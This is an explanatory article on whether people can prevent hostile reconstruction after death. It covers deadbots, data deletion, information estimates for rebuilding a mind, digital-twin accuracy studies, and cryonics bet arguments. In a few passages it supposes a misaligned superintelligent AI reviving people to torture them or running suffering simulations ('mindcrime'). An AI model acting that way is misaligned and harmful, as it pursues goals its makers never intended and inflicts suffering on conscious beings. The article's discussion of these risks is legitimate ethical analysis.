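# Preventing Hostile Digital Revival: Data Deletion, Do-Not-Reconstruct Directives and Limits on Reconstruction

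## What it means to reconstruct a dead person, and who might do it with ill intent

Hostile digital revival is a hypothetical event in which a person or an AI system uses the records a dead person left behind to build a conscious version of that person, and then mistreats it. Nobody can do this in 2026, though companies already sell chatbots, cloned voices and video avatars that imitate the dead for the people who miss them. People who fear revival are extrapolating from these products and from expectations of far more capable AI. For anyone who does not want to be revived, the practical question is whether they can do anything now to stop a stranger from bringing them back.

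Three terms help separate what is real from what is conjectural. A *trace* is any surviving record of information about a person, such as a text message, a voice recording, a diary, a DNA sample or a friend's memory. A *reconstruction* is a working model of a particular person built from traces, whether or not it is conscious. A *revival* is a reconstruction that is conscious and that, on some views of identity, is the original person living again.

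### Three ways to model a mind

The most literal method starts with the brain. In a version the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading*, technicians freeze a brain, record the positions and connections of its neurons layer by layer, and load this data into a computer model that simulates neural behaviour. If the model is good enough, it behaves as the brain did.

Emulating a human brain is a long way off. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) divides the job into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running the emulation in some kind of body. It gives little space to noninvasive methods such as fMRI and EEG because they can't pick out individual neurons. Work on flies is further along. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fruit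 fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the research institute HHMI Janelia with Google and other partners. Enthusiasts soon connected the map to video games, and at least one onlooker worried that they were torturing the fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. A wiring map is in essence a large table of how many synapses run from one neuron to another. It leaves out each synapse's strength, the time a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of each cell, so anyone who wants to simulate the brain from the map has to guess those numbers, borrow them from other research or fit them.

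Scanning also needs a brain that someone has preserved. A person who feared only this method could choose cremation and stop there.

Reconstruction from traces does not require the person's brain. Chalmers mentions it briefly as "reconstructive uploading", and Alexey Turchin describes it in detail in *Digital Immortality* (2018). A future superintelligent AI would collect every surviving trace of a person and infer from those traces the mind that produced them. Turchin's companion piece, *You Only Live Twice*, sketches several ways the AI might do this. It could adjust a general model of a human mind, implanting memories and testing behaviour until the model matches the records. It could order a person's posts by date and learn to predict the next one, much as language models predict text. Or it could simulate the person's whole life from their DNA and early circumstances, correcting the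 simulation wherever it departs from the records. Turchin concedes that the adjusted general model would be rough, in some sense a very advanced chatbot.

Turchin wants the dead to be reconstructed, and wrote the 2018 paper partly as a manual for people who hope to be revived. It lists material that would help, including DNA, digital footprints, security-camera recordings, medical data and the memories of relatives. Someone who doesn't want to be reconstructed can use the same list to see what they would have to get rid of.

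A *sideload* is cheaper, and people can make one today. Someone writes a long description of a person, including core facts, habits, memories and samples of their speech, and instructs a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to act as that person based on it. Usually the subject is alive and helps by correcting the model's answers until they sound right. The word comes from a novel by Greg Egan, in which a man who expects to die builds such a model to look after his son. But the technique also works, to some extent, without the subject's help or knowledge. A former partner with ten years of messages could write a fair description, though it is unclear how many facts a convincing one needs.

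### Imitation and revival

A *deadbot* is a present-day AI system that imitates a dead person in conversation, voice or video. *Remember You* (2026), a study of how people use deadbots, lists chat logs, emails, social media posts and voice recordings as the usual raw material.

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) recounts the history of Project December, a website that made headlines in 2021 when a young man, Joshua Barbeau, used it to talk with a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death. OpenAI, which supplied the site's language model, temporarily cut off access, citing concern about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent. Project December then moved to its own models, and it still invites customers to simulate the dead for a small fee. In July 2026, CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*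 described other startups that build simulations from emails, photos and voice recordings. In October, Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) reported that the market is growing. Some places have laws that affect these services.

Deadbots can feel real to the people who use them. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study which suggests that emotional fit matters more than accuracy, so a bot could get facts about the dead person wrong and still seem like them. A mourner's sense that "it was really her" is therefore weak evidence that the bot portrays her accurately, and no evidence that it is conscious.

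Reviving a person would require the reconstruction to be conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be. On biological theories, only living things can be conscious, while on functionalist theories the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and argues for it by imagining that a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so their consciousness must either vanish at one replacement, fade over many, or stay. It seems very unlikely that replacing one tiny component could end consciousness. If it faded, the person would lose most of their experience while believing, and telling everyone, that nothing had happened. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to take seriously and concludes that consciousness most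 plausibly stays throughout.

The argument covers a machine that duplicates the brain's organisation part by part. A deadbot only produces sentences that the dead person would probably have produced, so the argument, even if sound, is no reason to think that a deadbot feels anything. (Language models may or may not have some experience of their own, but it would not be the dead person's.) It is less clear whether the argument covers what a much stronger AI might build from traces, since matching a person's behaviour very closely might or might not require rebuilding the organisation behind it.

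The biological theory, if true, wouldn't rule out revival either. Turchin's 2018 paper points out that a superintelligence could grow a brain from biological neurons and put the reconstructed mind into it. This is all conjecture, and only imitation exists in 2026.

### When a person is beyond recovery

In 1992, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition of death that suits this subject better than a stopped heart does. In Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death*, a person is dead once the structures that encode memory and personality are so disrupted that recovering them is impossible even in principle. Merkle gives the example of a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. It stops working, but the magnetic pattern on its disk survives, and with enough effort an engineer could restore the machine with its memory intact. Burning the computer and stirring the ashes would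 make recovery impossible, and cremation does the same to a brain.

Merkle was defending cryonics, the practice of preserving bodies at very low temperature in the hope of later repair, and wanted to show that many patients whom doctors pronounce dead are not yet past saving. Someone who fears revival can use the same definition to describe the state they hope to reach. "In principle" refers to physical law as now understood, and Merkle grants that a surprise such as workable time travel would change the verdict. A more pressing problem is that the criterion concerns the brain, while traces of a person are scattered across other people's phones, attics and bodies. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, suggest that hypothetical technologies could recover the information in a mind even after the brain is completely destroyed. If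 they are right, cremation removes one source of information but leaves letters, photographs and relatives' DNA. But nobody has shown that such traces are enough to determine a particular mind, and for many people they may fall far short.

A successful reconstruction might be the same person, a copy, or a stranger with that person's memories. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish *informational identity*, the degree of similarity between two minds, from *observer identity*, the question of whether my exact copy would be me, which nobody can measure. Chalmers imagines that Dave uploads his brain and survives the procedure, so that BioDave and DigiDave exist side by side. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not, but then it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. People who think survival consists in psychological continuity tend to be more hopeful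 about uploading than people who think it requires the living brain, and Chalmers says he is unsure. People have a selfish reason to prevent their own hostile revival if the reconstruction would be them. If it would be a stranger, they still have the reason everybody has to prevent a stranger's torture.

### Who might do it

A *hostile reconstructor* is anyone who reconstructs a person to harm or exploit the reconstruction, or without caring whether it suffers. A *benevolent reconstructor* acts for the person's good and would respect a refusal. Many people fit neither definition. For example, a widow who builds a deadbot of her husband after he asked her not to means no harm, but she overrides his refusal.

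It is therefore worth asking separately what a reconstructor wants and whether any court could stop them.

| Reconstructor | Likely motive | Can the law reach them? |
|---|---|---|
| Grieving relatives | Comfort, remembrance | Yes; they are easy to identify and mostly want to comply |
| Careless companies | Profit, with little thought for the person modelled | Yes, where a suitable law exists and the company has a presence |
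| Criminals and personal enemies | Money, revenge, cruelty | Only if someone finds them |
| Abusive states | Control, intimidation, information | Hardly; they run the courts |
| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) | Whatever its goals happen to favour | No, once humans have lost control of it |

Most documented cases involve relatives, companies or fans. Spitale and Germani describe a 2025 sentencing hearing in Arizona at which the family of Chris Pelkey, who was killed in a road-rage incident, played an AI video of him forgiving the man who shot him. The family meant well, and the judge praised the video, but Pelkey never said those words. Reconstructions made out of affection can also be unwelcome, as when fans of the late singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him and outraged his parents. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) distinguishes ghosts that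 people create of themselves while alive from those made by third parties, with or without the dead person's authorisation. Permission is separate from motive, so a rule based only on motive would have allowed the avatar of Qiao.

Spitale and Germani worry that a company could build an avatar of someone's grandfather from whatever data it can scrape or buy, and only then offer it to the family for a monthly fee. This scenario is hypothetical, though every component of it exists. Criminals could also exploit reconstruction. Swindlers already clone the voices of living people to trick relatives out of money, and a dead relative's voice would be no harder to copy from old recordings.

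Abusive states might also reconstruct the dead, though this is an inference from what companies have already done. The Chinese company SenseTime used a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to deliver a speech months after his death. A government that persecutes living dissidents could use the same technique to show a dead one recanting on television, and its own courts would be unlikely to object. Revival by a misaligned AI is even more speculative. Turchin's *You Only Live Twice* includes the possibility that a hostile AI might revive people to torture them among the ethical problems of technological resurrection. *S-risk FAQ* explains a related possibility, for which the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the word *mindcrime*, in which a superintelligent AI's own thought processes contain simulated people who suffer. An AI could run such simulations because they are useful to it, without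 hating or caring about the people in them.

Any defence that depends on rules is therefore least effective against the reconstructors who might do the most damage. Rules work best on relatives and on companies with a reputation to lose, who have the least wish to hurt anyone.

### Suffering risk and the three defences

Someone could use a reconstruction to put false words in a dead person's mouth, defraud the living or expose secrets. If revival ever becomes possible, they could also make the person live against their will, force them to work or torture them. The worst of these harms connect the subject to *suffering risk*, or s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on a scale vastly beyond everything that has happened on Earth so far. According to *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, an s-risk threatens to create terrible conscious experiences,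 while most other risks to humanity's future threaten to drastically reduce the number of conscious experiences.

People also use the term more loosely for the risk that one revived person suffers extremely for a very long time, though one victim's suffering is not astronomical in scale. The two risks are connected because whoever holds a digital mind could copy it many times. Such a mind also need not age or die of its injuries. Its life could become what Daniel Story calls a *trap situation*, one that is permanently not worth living and that the person living it cannot end.

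There are, in principle, three defences against hostile reconstruction. People can leave less data behind by deleting records or not creating them. They can write a *do-not-reconstruct directive*, an instruction that forbids their reconstruction or sets conditions on it. Governments and AI developers can restrict who is able to reconstruct people, which would also protect those who left no directive.

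## How much information a reconstruction needs

Deleting records protects a person only if it leaves too little information for a reconstruction. The amount needed depends on the goal. Identifying one person out of all humanity takes a few dozen bits, where each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Making a chatbot whose survey answers somewhat resemble a given person's takes a few pages of text. Nobody knows how much information a revival would take, because nobody has carried one out, but Alexey Turchin has tried to estimate it.

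### Working backwards from traces to a mind

Turchin treats reconstruction as an *inverse problem*, which means working out a process from its output. Given the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, most people will guess that the rule is to square each whole number in turn. The guess is safe because the rule is short compared with the list it can generate, no simpler rule fits, and finding it takes little computation. These are Turchin's three conditions for recovering a function in full, and he argues that a human mind doesn't meet them.

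A brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each takes a thousand bits to describe, describing them all takes 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> bytes. Turchin estimates that a person's speech and movement produce about a kilobyte of data a second, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes over 70 years. Even a complete recording of someone's behaviour would therefore hold about 5,000 times less data than a description of their wiring. On this argument, many different brains could have produced the same recording, and nobody could work out from it which one did.

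So Turchin aims only for a model that produces the same output within some margin of error. People lose neurons and forget most of what happens to them without becoming someone else, so a reconstructor probably doesn't need the exact wiring.

Turchin proposes ranking facts about a person by how well they predict behaviour. Someone who slept eight hours last night will probably do so again tonight, but the minute at which they opened a spam email predicts nothing. Turchin also wants the facts to be distinctive and to matter to who the person is. Nearly everybody has ten fingers, so a reconstructor can assume this without a record. An alarm clock that rings at 12:01 every day is unusual and predictable, but its owner would be the same person if it rang at 12:02. A preference for Vermeer over Raphael does matter to who someone is, though it seldom affects what they do.

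Once the most predictive facts are in the model, each additional fact improves it less. Deletion helps more if this decline is slow, because the predictive power is then spread over many facts and each deleted record would make the reconstruction less accurate. If a few dozen facts held nearly all the predictive power, deleting thousands of minor records would achieve little while those few survived, and the strongest ones (sex, age, birthplace, native language) are among the hardest to hide. Turchin guesses that the decline is slow for most people, but adds that measuring it would take extensive psychological research.

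Many traces don't describe a trait. Handwriting identifies the writer, but nobody can deduce from a page of it how the writer's brain controls the hand. Turchin compares such traces to a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can check that it produces the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code alone. An AI could use traces in a similar way, by simulating candidate minds and rejecting any that would not have written the person's letters in the same handwriting. The search could take a vast amount of computing, so Turchin thinks only a superintelligence could do it.

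More computing power also cannot make up for missing information. Suppose that specifying a mind takes *M* bits beyond what is common to all humans, and that the traces supply *T* bits about it. If all candidates are equally likely initially, about 2<sup>*M*−*T*</sup> of them will match the traces. When *T* is much smaller than *M*, the AI has to choose among a huge number of possible people who would all have left the same traces.

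Turchin's estimate of *M* starts from memory experiments that Landauer published in 1986, which put conscious memory at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Other figures are higher; the savant Kim Peek, for example, knew 12,000 books by heart, roughly 6 gigabytes of text. Turchin settles on 1 gigabyte, a ten-millionth of the figure for the wiring, and supposes that most of this is junk or common knowledge. The remaining "essential memories" would fit into about 10 megabytes, or 10,000 pages.

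The last step is the weakest, because Turchin cites no experiment that separates essential memories from junk. Ten megabytes is also about the most that Turchin thinks a person could record in 100 days of doing nothing but describing themselves, and that limit depends on how fast people talk and write, not on how much of a mind matters. Landauer's subjects memorised words and images, so his estimate leaves out temperament.

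Turchin offers two standards for how close a copy must come to the original. On the *strict criterion*, a copy is the same person if it differs from the original by less than people change during one night's sleep. Turchin estimates that people lose roughly 0.1 per cent of their personal data overnight, so the copy's behaviour would have to be 99.9 per cent similar. On the *mild criterion*, the copy may differ as much as someone who has forgotten the past year, and who may have lost more than half their memories. The copy must still have a mostly intact core of identifying knowledge, such as a name, a native language and a family, and both the person and their circle would have to recognise the copy. Turchin concedes that reconstruction from traces could meet the mild criterion but not the strict one, if only because records rarely cover a person's last days.

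The mild criterion gets its appeal from cases of illness, which may not be a good guide to reconstruction. A patient who wakes from a coma missing a year of memories still has the same brain, temper and habits, but a model that lacks a year because nobody recorded it may lack the temper and habits too.

### Identifying a person and specifying a mind

Turchin describes facts as slicing the space of possible minds. Learning that someone was born female cuts it almost in half. The same picture explains why it takes so few facts to identify somebody. Each fact that halves the number of candidates supplies one bit, and the number of halvings that reduce 8 billion people to one is

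log<sub>2</sub>(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9.

So 33 bits single out any living person. Adding the dead, perhaps 100 billion of them, raises the figure only to 37.

A few ordinary facts can be enough to identify a person. Sex provides 1 bit of information. A full date of birth provides about 14.8 bits if births are spread evenly over 80 years, which gives 29,200 possible dates. Living in a particular town of 20,000 people provides another 18.6 bits. If the three facts are independent, they total 34.4 bits and will usually point to one person.

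Reconstructing a mind takes far more information than identifying a person. Turchin's figure of 10 megabytes is 80 million bits, about 2.4 million times the 33 bits needed for identification. Identification needs so little because it only picks someone from a list of people who already exist. Similarly, an eight-character shelf mark can lead a reader to a thousand-page novel, but it won't help anyone rewrite the book if the library burns down. Once a person's brain is gone, the 33 bits still specify whom to rebuild, but they are almost useless for doing it.

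Identification does let a reconstructor link a forum account, a medical file and a box of letters to the same person and combine their contents.

### Tests of digital twins

All the measurements so far concern imitation. Researchers give a language model data about a living volunteer, ask it to answer new questions as the volunteer would, and compare its answers with the volunteer's own. They often call such a model a *digital twin*.

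In an influential early test, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. A language model, at first GPT-4o, read each transcript and predicted the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later, and their consistency served as the benchmark.

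In the original analysis, the agents scored 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score is relative to how accurately people reproduced their own answers, so the agents were right less often than the number suggests. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70 per cent on the same scale. A revision from November 2026 repeats the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures.

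| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| One fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The whole interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

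The one-fifth row is close to a deletion experiment, because the researchers removed 80 per cent of each interview at random, leaving roughly 1,300 words. Accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, and the remaining text kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic facts. On this evidence, somebody who destroyed four fifths of such a record would gain very little protection. But an interview is much denser than the records most people leave, because the interviewer asks about important things and follows up. People can also choose which records to delete, so they might do better than random removal by deleting everything on a subject.

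Participants also played five economic games for real money, and the interview-based predictions of their choices were about as far off as guessing that everyone would make the average choice.

Other researchers have found much weaker results. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's first twins reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, or about 87.7 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, on people from the same sample and compared their answers with their twins' answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable,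 and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, only 0.119 below the full twins.

Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins captured differences between people. The correlation between twins and humans averaged 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version. Adding nearly 500 answers per person made the twins slightly better at capturing these differences but barely improved their accuracy.

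The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new matters, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, whereas much of the General Social Survey covers subjects that come up when people talk about their lives for two hours. Park and colleagues found that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, also got better results when the new questions resembled the old ones. They built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 questions held back from the same survey. In one typical set-up, accuracy rose from 70.6 per cent with demographic facts to 76.2 per cent with all 728 further answers, and the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.50. A twin seems to do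 well on subjects its data cover and to answer like a typical person on others.

Kinzinger and Hartmann added the answers in four equal batches. On average, the first batch did not improve accuracy, the second and third produced most of the gain, and the fourth added about a point. They had ranked the questions by how evenly the population's answers were spread, reasoning that a question everyone answers alike doesn't help tell people apart, but random batches worked just as well. This counts against a simple version of Turchin's ranking, though Turchin would rank facts by what they predict, which Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) offers some support for ranking facts that way. In one wave of data, a method that learned which earlier answers bear on which new questions raised exact accuracy to 62.3 per cent, from 57.3 per cent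 when the model was given everything. If relevance matters most, a fact's value depends on what the reconstructor wants to predict, which the person deciding what to delete can't know.

Ordinary traces may also be poorer material than surveys and interviews. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the results, and adding more text did not reliably reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so a current model might do better with the same posts.

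Better models raise accuracy. In Park and colleagues' comparison, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 added about 4 points. The gain was nearly as large when the model had only demographic facts, which suggests that the newer model is mainly better at guessing about people in general. Deleting one's own records does not prevent that kind of improvement.

### Turchin's own sideload

None of this evidence comes close to testing Turchin's figure of 10 megabytes. The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' studies used about 128,000 characters per person, roughly an eightieth of that amount.

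*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes a much larger case, Turchin's own sideload. By the summer of 2024 it had a file of about 300,000 tokens of facts (a token is a few characters of text) and another of about 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries. Some of the models that ran it could take in only part of this. Turchin judged it 70 per cent correct on facts and 20 per cent accurate in "vibe" (style and personality), with almost no ability to produce original insights. Turchin estimated that it contained about a tenth of the memories a person could in principle write down. It also came across as more vulgar and aggressive than Turchin, probably because the language model fell back on stereotypes about people of Turchin's age and nationality.

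This is one case, the subject graded the results, and the models are two years old. Still, even with the subject's full cooperation and over a million tokens, the model reproduced most of the biography correctly but got most of the personality wrong.

A finished sideload is itself a trace. Zohny (2025), in *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, points out that an adversary could interview a replica at length and train a new model on its answers. Destroying the diaries after publishing a sideload therefore removes little of the information needed for a reconstruction.

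### Would a hundred facts do for a person in pain?

Turchin and Sitelew suggest starting a sideload with about 100 core facts, and preferably 500. A commenter on Turchin's sideloading post argued that a hostile reconstructor who wants to recreate someone in pain might need even fewer, perhaps under 100, because a person in pain has no time to remember much of their past. If this is right, deletion is close to hopeless, because almost everyone leaves 100 facts behind. The commenter recommends diluting one's records with false facts instead.

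The argument is partly right. Severe pain does make it hard to remember, and people don't think a patient in agony has stopped being themselves because they can't recall their schooldays. But the patient still has those memories and can recall them when the pain eases. If the thin model's pain stopped, it would have no memories of a past to recall and would have to invent them.

The list also contains very little information. If each of the 100 facts picks out one of a thousand equally likely possibilities, it provides about 10 bits, for a total of about 1,000. That is plenty to identify the person, but it is only an 80,000th of Turchin's 10 megabytes, and an immense number of possible people would fit the list. Park and colleagues' results suggest how generic such a model would be today. With only the paragraph that participants wrote about themselves, the language model did about as well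 as it would have by giving everyone the most common answer.

A model built from only 100 facts would not be the person by Turchin's own standards. It fails his strict criterion. It could meet part of the mild one, since 100 facts can include a name, a native language and a family, but that criterion allows for the loss of a year, not of nearly a whole life. Calling a model someone's twin means only that the two are very alike. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) argues that today's personalised models don't achieve even that, and a model built from 100 facts would be even less like the person.

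The claim also proves too much, because if a person's history makes no difference to what agony is like, a model given no facts about anyone would suffer in the same way. The list would only attach a name to the model, so the victim would be no more the person the list describes than anyone else.

The thin model could still involve harm. If it were conscious, its pain would matter as much as any stranger's, and it might sincerely believe it was the dead person. Even today, a deadbot with no consciousness could torment a widow by using the right names and pleading in her husband's voice. Deleting data offers little protection against either harm, but neither involves reviving the person who deleted it.

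### Deleting half, or nearly all

Whether deletion works depends on how much data is left rather than what share was deleted. Someone who deletes 90 per cent of 100 megabytes of messages still leaves 10 megabytes, as much as Turchin thinks is needed to reconstruct a mind, though a lot of it would be repetition. Someone with only 12 megabytes could delete half and leave 6, well below that estimate.

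Perfect agreement in behaviour may be too strict a test for a copy. Park and colleagues' participants repeated only 79.5 per cent of their own survey answers after two weeks, and they were presumably still the same people. If the strict criterion is right, most people are safe without deleting anything, but it would be unwise to rely on this just because hardly anyone records 99.9 per cent of what they do and think.

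On the mild criterion, deleting half of one's traces would help only people whose records are near the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is. It would not help prevent identification, and if other traces resemble the interviews, it would barely affect the quality of a present-day imitation.

Deleting nearly everything is more likely to work. The 33 bits would probably survive, since a date of birth and a home town supply most of them. A deadbot would have to rely on demographic stereotypes, which might satisfy a stranger but probably not a close relative. If Turchin's guess of 10 megabytes is roughly right, a would-be reviver would lack most of what the mild criterion requires, and even a superintelligence would have to fill the gaps with plausible invention, so the result would most likely be somebody else. This assumes that the deleted records are really gone and that friends'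 data cannot predict what they contained. It also depends heavily on Turchin's guess. If a mind needed only 100 kilobytes, a few long interviews or some months of email would be enough, and a person who had deleted 99 per cent of a large archive might still have left too much.

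## The argument that being reconstructable is a bad bet

Nobody has ever revived a person from records, so people need a reason to take the danger seriously before they go to the trouble of leaving fewer records. The best-developed reason comes from a debate about cryonics, the freezing of the dead. That debate concerns only conscious revival, which is hypothetical, and not the chatbots that companies sell today.

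### Ettinger's case for the freezer

Robert Ettinger, a physics instructor, made the first serious proposal for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He argued that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave" even for people who doubt that science will ever revive them. He reasoned that they would be dead anyway if the attempt failed, but would live again in a much better age if it worked. He thought this prize was large enough to justify taking even slim odds.

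In game theory, an option is *weakly dominant* if it does at least as well as the alternative in every outcome and better in at least one. On Ettinger's account, being frozen is weakly dominant over being buried. Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to estimate the probability of revival, which could be one in ten or one in a million, so long as it isn't zero. The argument leaves out the price, now $80,000 or more, but advocates regard that as trivial beside a life that might last indefinitely.

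The same reasoning fits data even better, because keeping one's diaries and emails takes almost no money or effort. These records might make the writer's revival possible if anyone ever revives people from such traces, and they do no harm if nobody does.

### Story's trap objection

The philosopher Daniel Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, replies that the freezer could lead to something worse than the grave. The reply can be set out as follows:

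1. Some lives are worse than death.
2. A person living such a life may be unable to end it.
3. People who choose preservation have little control over who revives them, or into what.
4. Revival into such a life is a live possibility.
5. Therefore, preservation could leave a person worse off than death, and it is not a bet without risk.

Few philosophers would deny that some lives are worse than death. Story points out that all the major theories of why death is bad allow for this, as does the Epicurean view that death isn't bad for the person who dies.

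Such a life is a trap situation if it can never become worth living again. Examples include the lives of many late-stage Alzheimer's patients with untreatable depression and that of a prisoner whose captors are slowly torturing him to death. People in a trap situation have no exit, whereas Ettinger had assumed that anyone who woke up and disliked the future could return to the freezer.

The point about control depends on how long storage may last, since a body may outlast the organisation that froze it. Today's cryonics organisations treat their patients with care and intend to continue, but their current staff can't bind whoever takes over.

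Story gives two examples of traps that a revived person might face. In one, future humans or a superintelligent AI revive someone and perform agonising research on them without scruples. In the other, a technology company uploads a person's mind to a virtual world that runs at 10,000 times normal speed. The person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company makes money from the world's residents and won't let them leave. It keeps the world running for 50 years, which the person experiences as 500,000.

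Horrors are easy to imagine, so Story uses evidence to separate live possibilities from idle ones. We know that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it is useful to them, and a revived person would be a rare source of knowledge about the past. Respectable theories of mind allow for uploading, and companies already run virtual worlds that some visitors find boring. Story sets aside the idea that we live in a simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because it is logically possible but no evidence supports it.

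An option is not weakly dominant if it has even one possible outcome worse than the alternative, however unlikely that outcome is. Story therefore needs only one such outcome to defeat Ettinger's argument and, like Ettinger, can avoid estimating probabilities.

For the same reason, the objection doesn't show that preservation is a bad bet. Driving to a job interview risks a crash, but it may still be sensible to go. Story accepts that cryonics could be a good bet despite the risk, and takes no position on whether a person can be justified in choosing it. But people who call it a good bet need to argue that traps are relatively unlikely, and Story thinks this may be impossible to show at present.

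Story's earlier essay, also called *Cryonics* (2022), went further. It compared declining cryonics to a bet that can neither win nor lose, and choosing it to a bet with unknown chances of winning and losing unknown sums. It concluded that declining is arguably "the safer and better option". Declining is certainly safer, but it is better only for someone who dislikes unknown risks more than they like unknown prizes, since not knowing the odds is no reason to expect a loss.

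The virtual world in the 2022 essay ran at 1,000 times normal speed, so its resident suffered for 50,000 years. By 2024 the figures had risen to 10,000 times normal speed and 500,000 years. These figures are only illustrations, but figures of this kind determine the result of any calculation that uses them.

### Judging a future life in advance

Story's second objection concerns the good outcome. An experience is *transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like and changes their core preferences and goals. Having a first child is the usual example. Beforehand, people don't know in detail what being a parent will be like for them, and they can't rely on their present preferences to judge it, because parenthood will change those preferences.

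Waking up in the distant future would probably be transformative too. Someone living in 400 BCE could not have said with confidence whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be. Ettinger allowed for only two outcomes, staying dead and living happily, and Story replies that nobody can assume they would be happy. A person could still rationally choose revival out of curiosity about the future, and ethnographic studies suggest that many cryonics customers choose it for that reason.

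Story intends the objection to apply to confident pessimism as well as confident optimism, but it probably creates more doubt about good revivals than about the worst ones. People today can't picture the pleasures of the year 3000, but they know what severe pain is like, and it is hard to believe that a change of preferences would make them welcome it. It is less clear that tedium would remain bad, since a person might change enough to enjoy the virtual world. A revival might also be far better than anyone can now imagine, so doubt about how good it would be is no reason to assume that it would be mediocre.

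### From frozen brains to records

Being trapped would be just as bad for someone reconstructed from emails as for someone revived after being frozen. But data is harder to control than a frozen brain, which has a custodian with a contract. Nobody has custody of all of a person's data. Relatives, companies and strangers each hold some, and anyone who copies it can use the copy without telling the others.

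Story's point about rarity doesn't apply to digital reconstruction. Only hundreds of people are in cryonic storage, so researchers might well value each one who could be revived. Billions of people leave digital records, so a historian who could reconstruct them would have many subjects to choose from.

Cryonics is also easier to avoid than revival from data. Ettinger was asking people to make a deliberate choice and spend a lot of money, so someone who fears cryonics can simply not sign up. Data traces pile up by default, so people who fear being revived from them have to decide how much effort to put into lowering the chance, and they probably can't bring it to zero.

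Traces are also poorer material for reconstruction than a well-preserved brain might be. If they contain too little to specify a mind, neither a friend nor an enemy can use them to bring the person back.

### The bet as an expected value

Story shows only that revival carries a risk. The stronger claim, that being reconstructable is a bad bet, requires weighing the risk against the hope. The usual way to do this is to calculate an *expected value*, which multiplies how good or bad each outcome is by its probability and adds up the results:

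EV = p(good) × V(good) − p(hostile) × V(hostile)

Here p(good) is the probability that somebody revives the person into a life worth living, and V(good) is how good that life would be for them. Likewise, p(hostile) is the probability that a hostile reconstructor revives them into a life worse than death, and V(hostile) is how bad that life would be for them, written as a positive number. Remaining dead has a value of zero. The argument concerns the records and remains of people who have died, and it gives no reason to end a life.

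Being reconstructable is a bad bet when EV is negative, which happens when

p(good) / p(hostile) < V(hostile) / V(good).

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. If a hostile revival would be 50 times as bad as a good revival would be good, the bet is worth taking only if a good revival is more than 50 times as likely as a hostile one.

Nobody knows any of these four quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a good revival is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a hostile one is 1 in 100,000, which makes a good revival 100 times as likely. Let each year of a good revival be worth +1.

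| Good revival | Hostile revival | Break-even ratio | EV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years at +1 | 1,000 years at −10 | 10 | +0.9 |
| 1,000 years at +1 | 1,000 years at −100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 years at +1 | 100,000 years at −10 | 1,000 | −9 |
| 100,000 years at +1 | 100,000 years at −10 | 10 | +90 |

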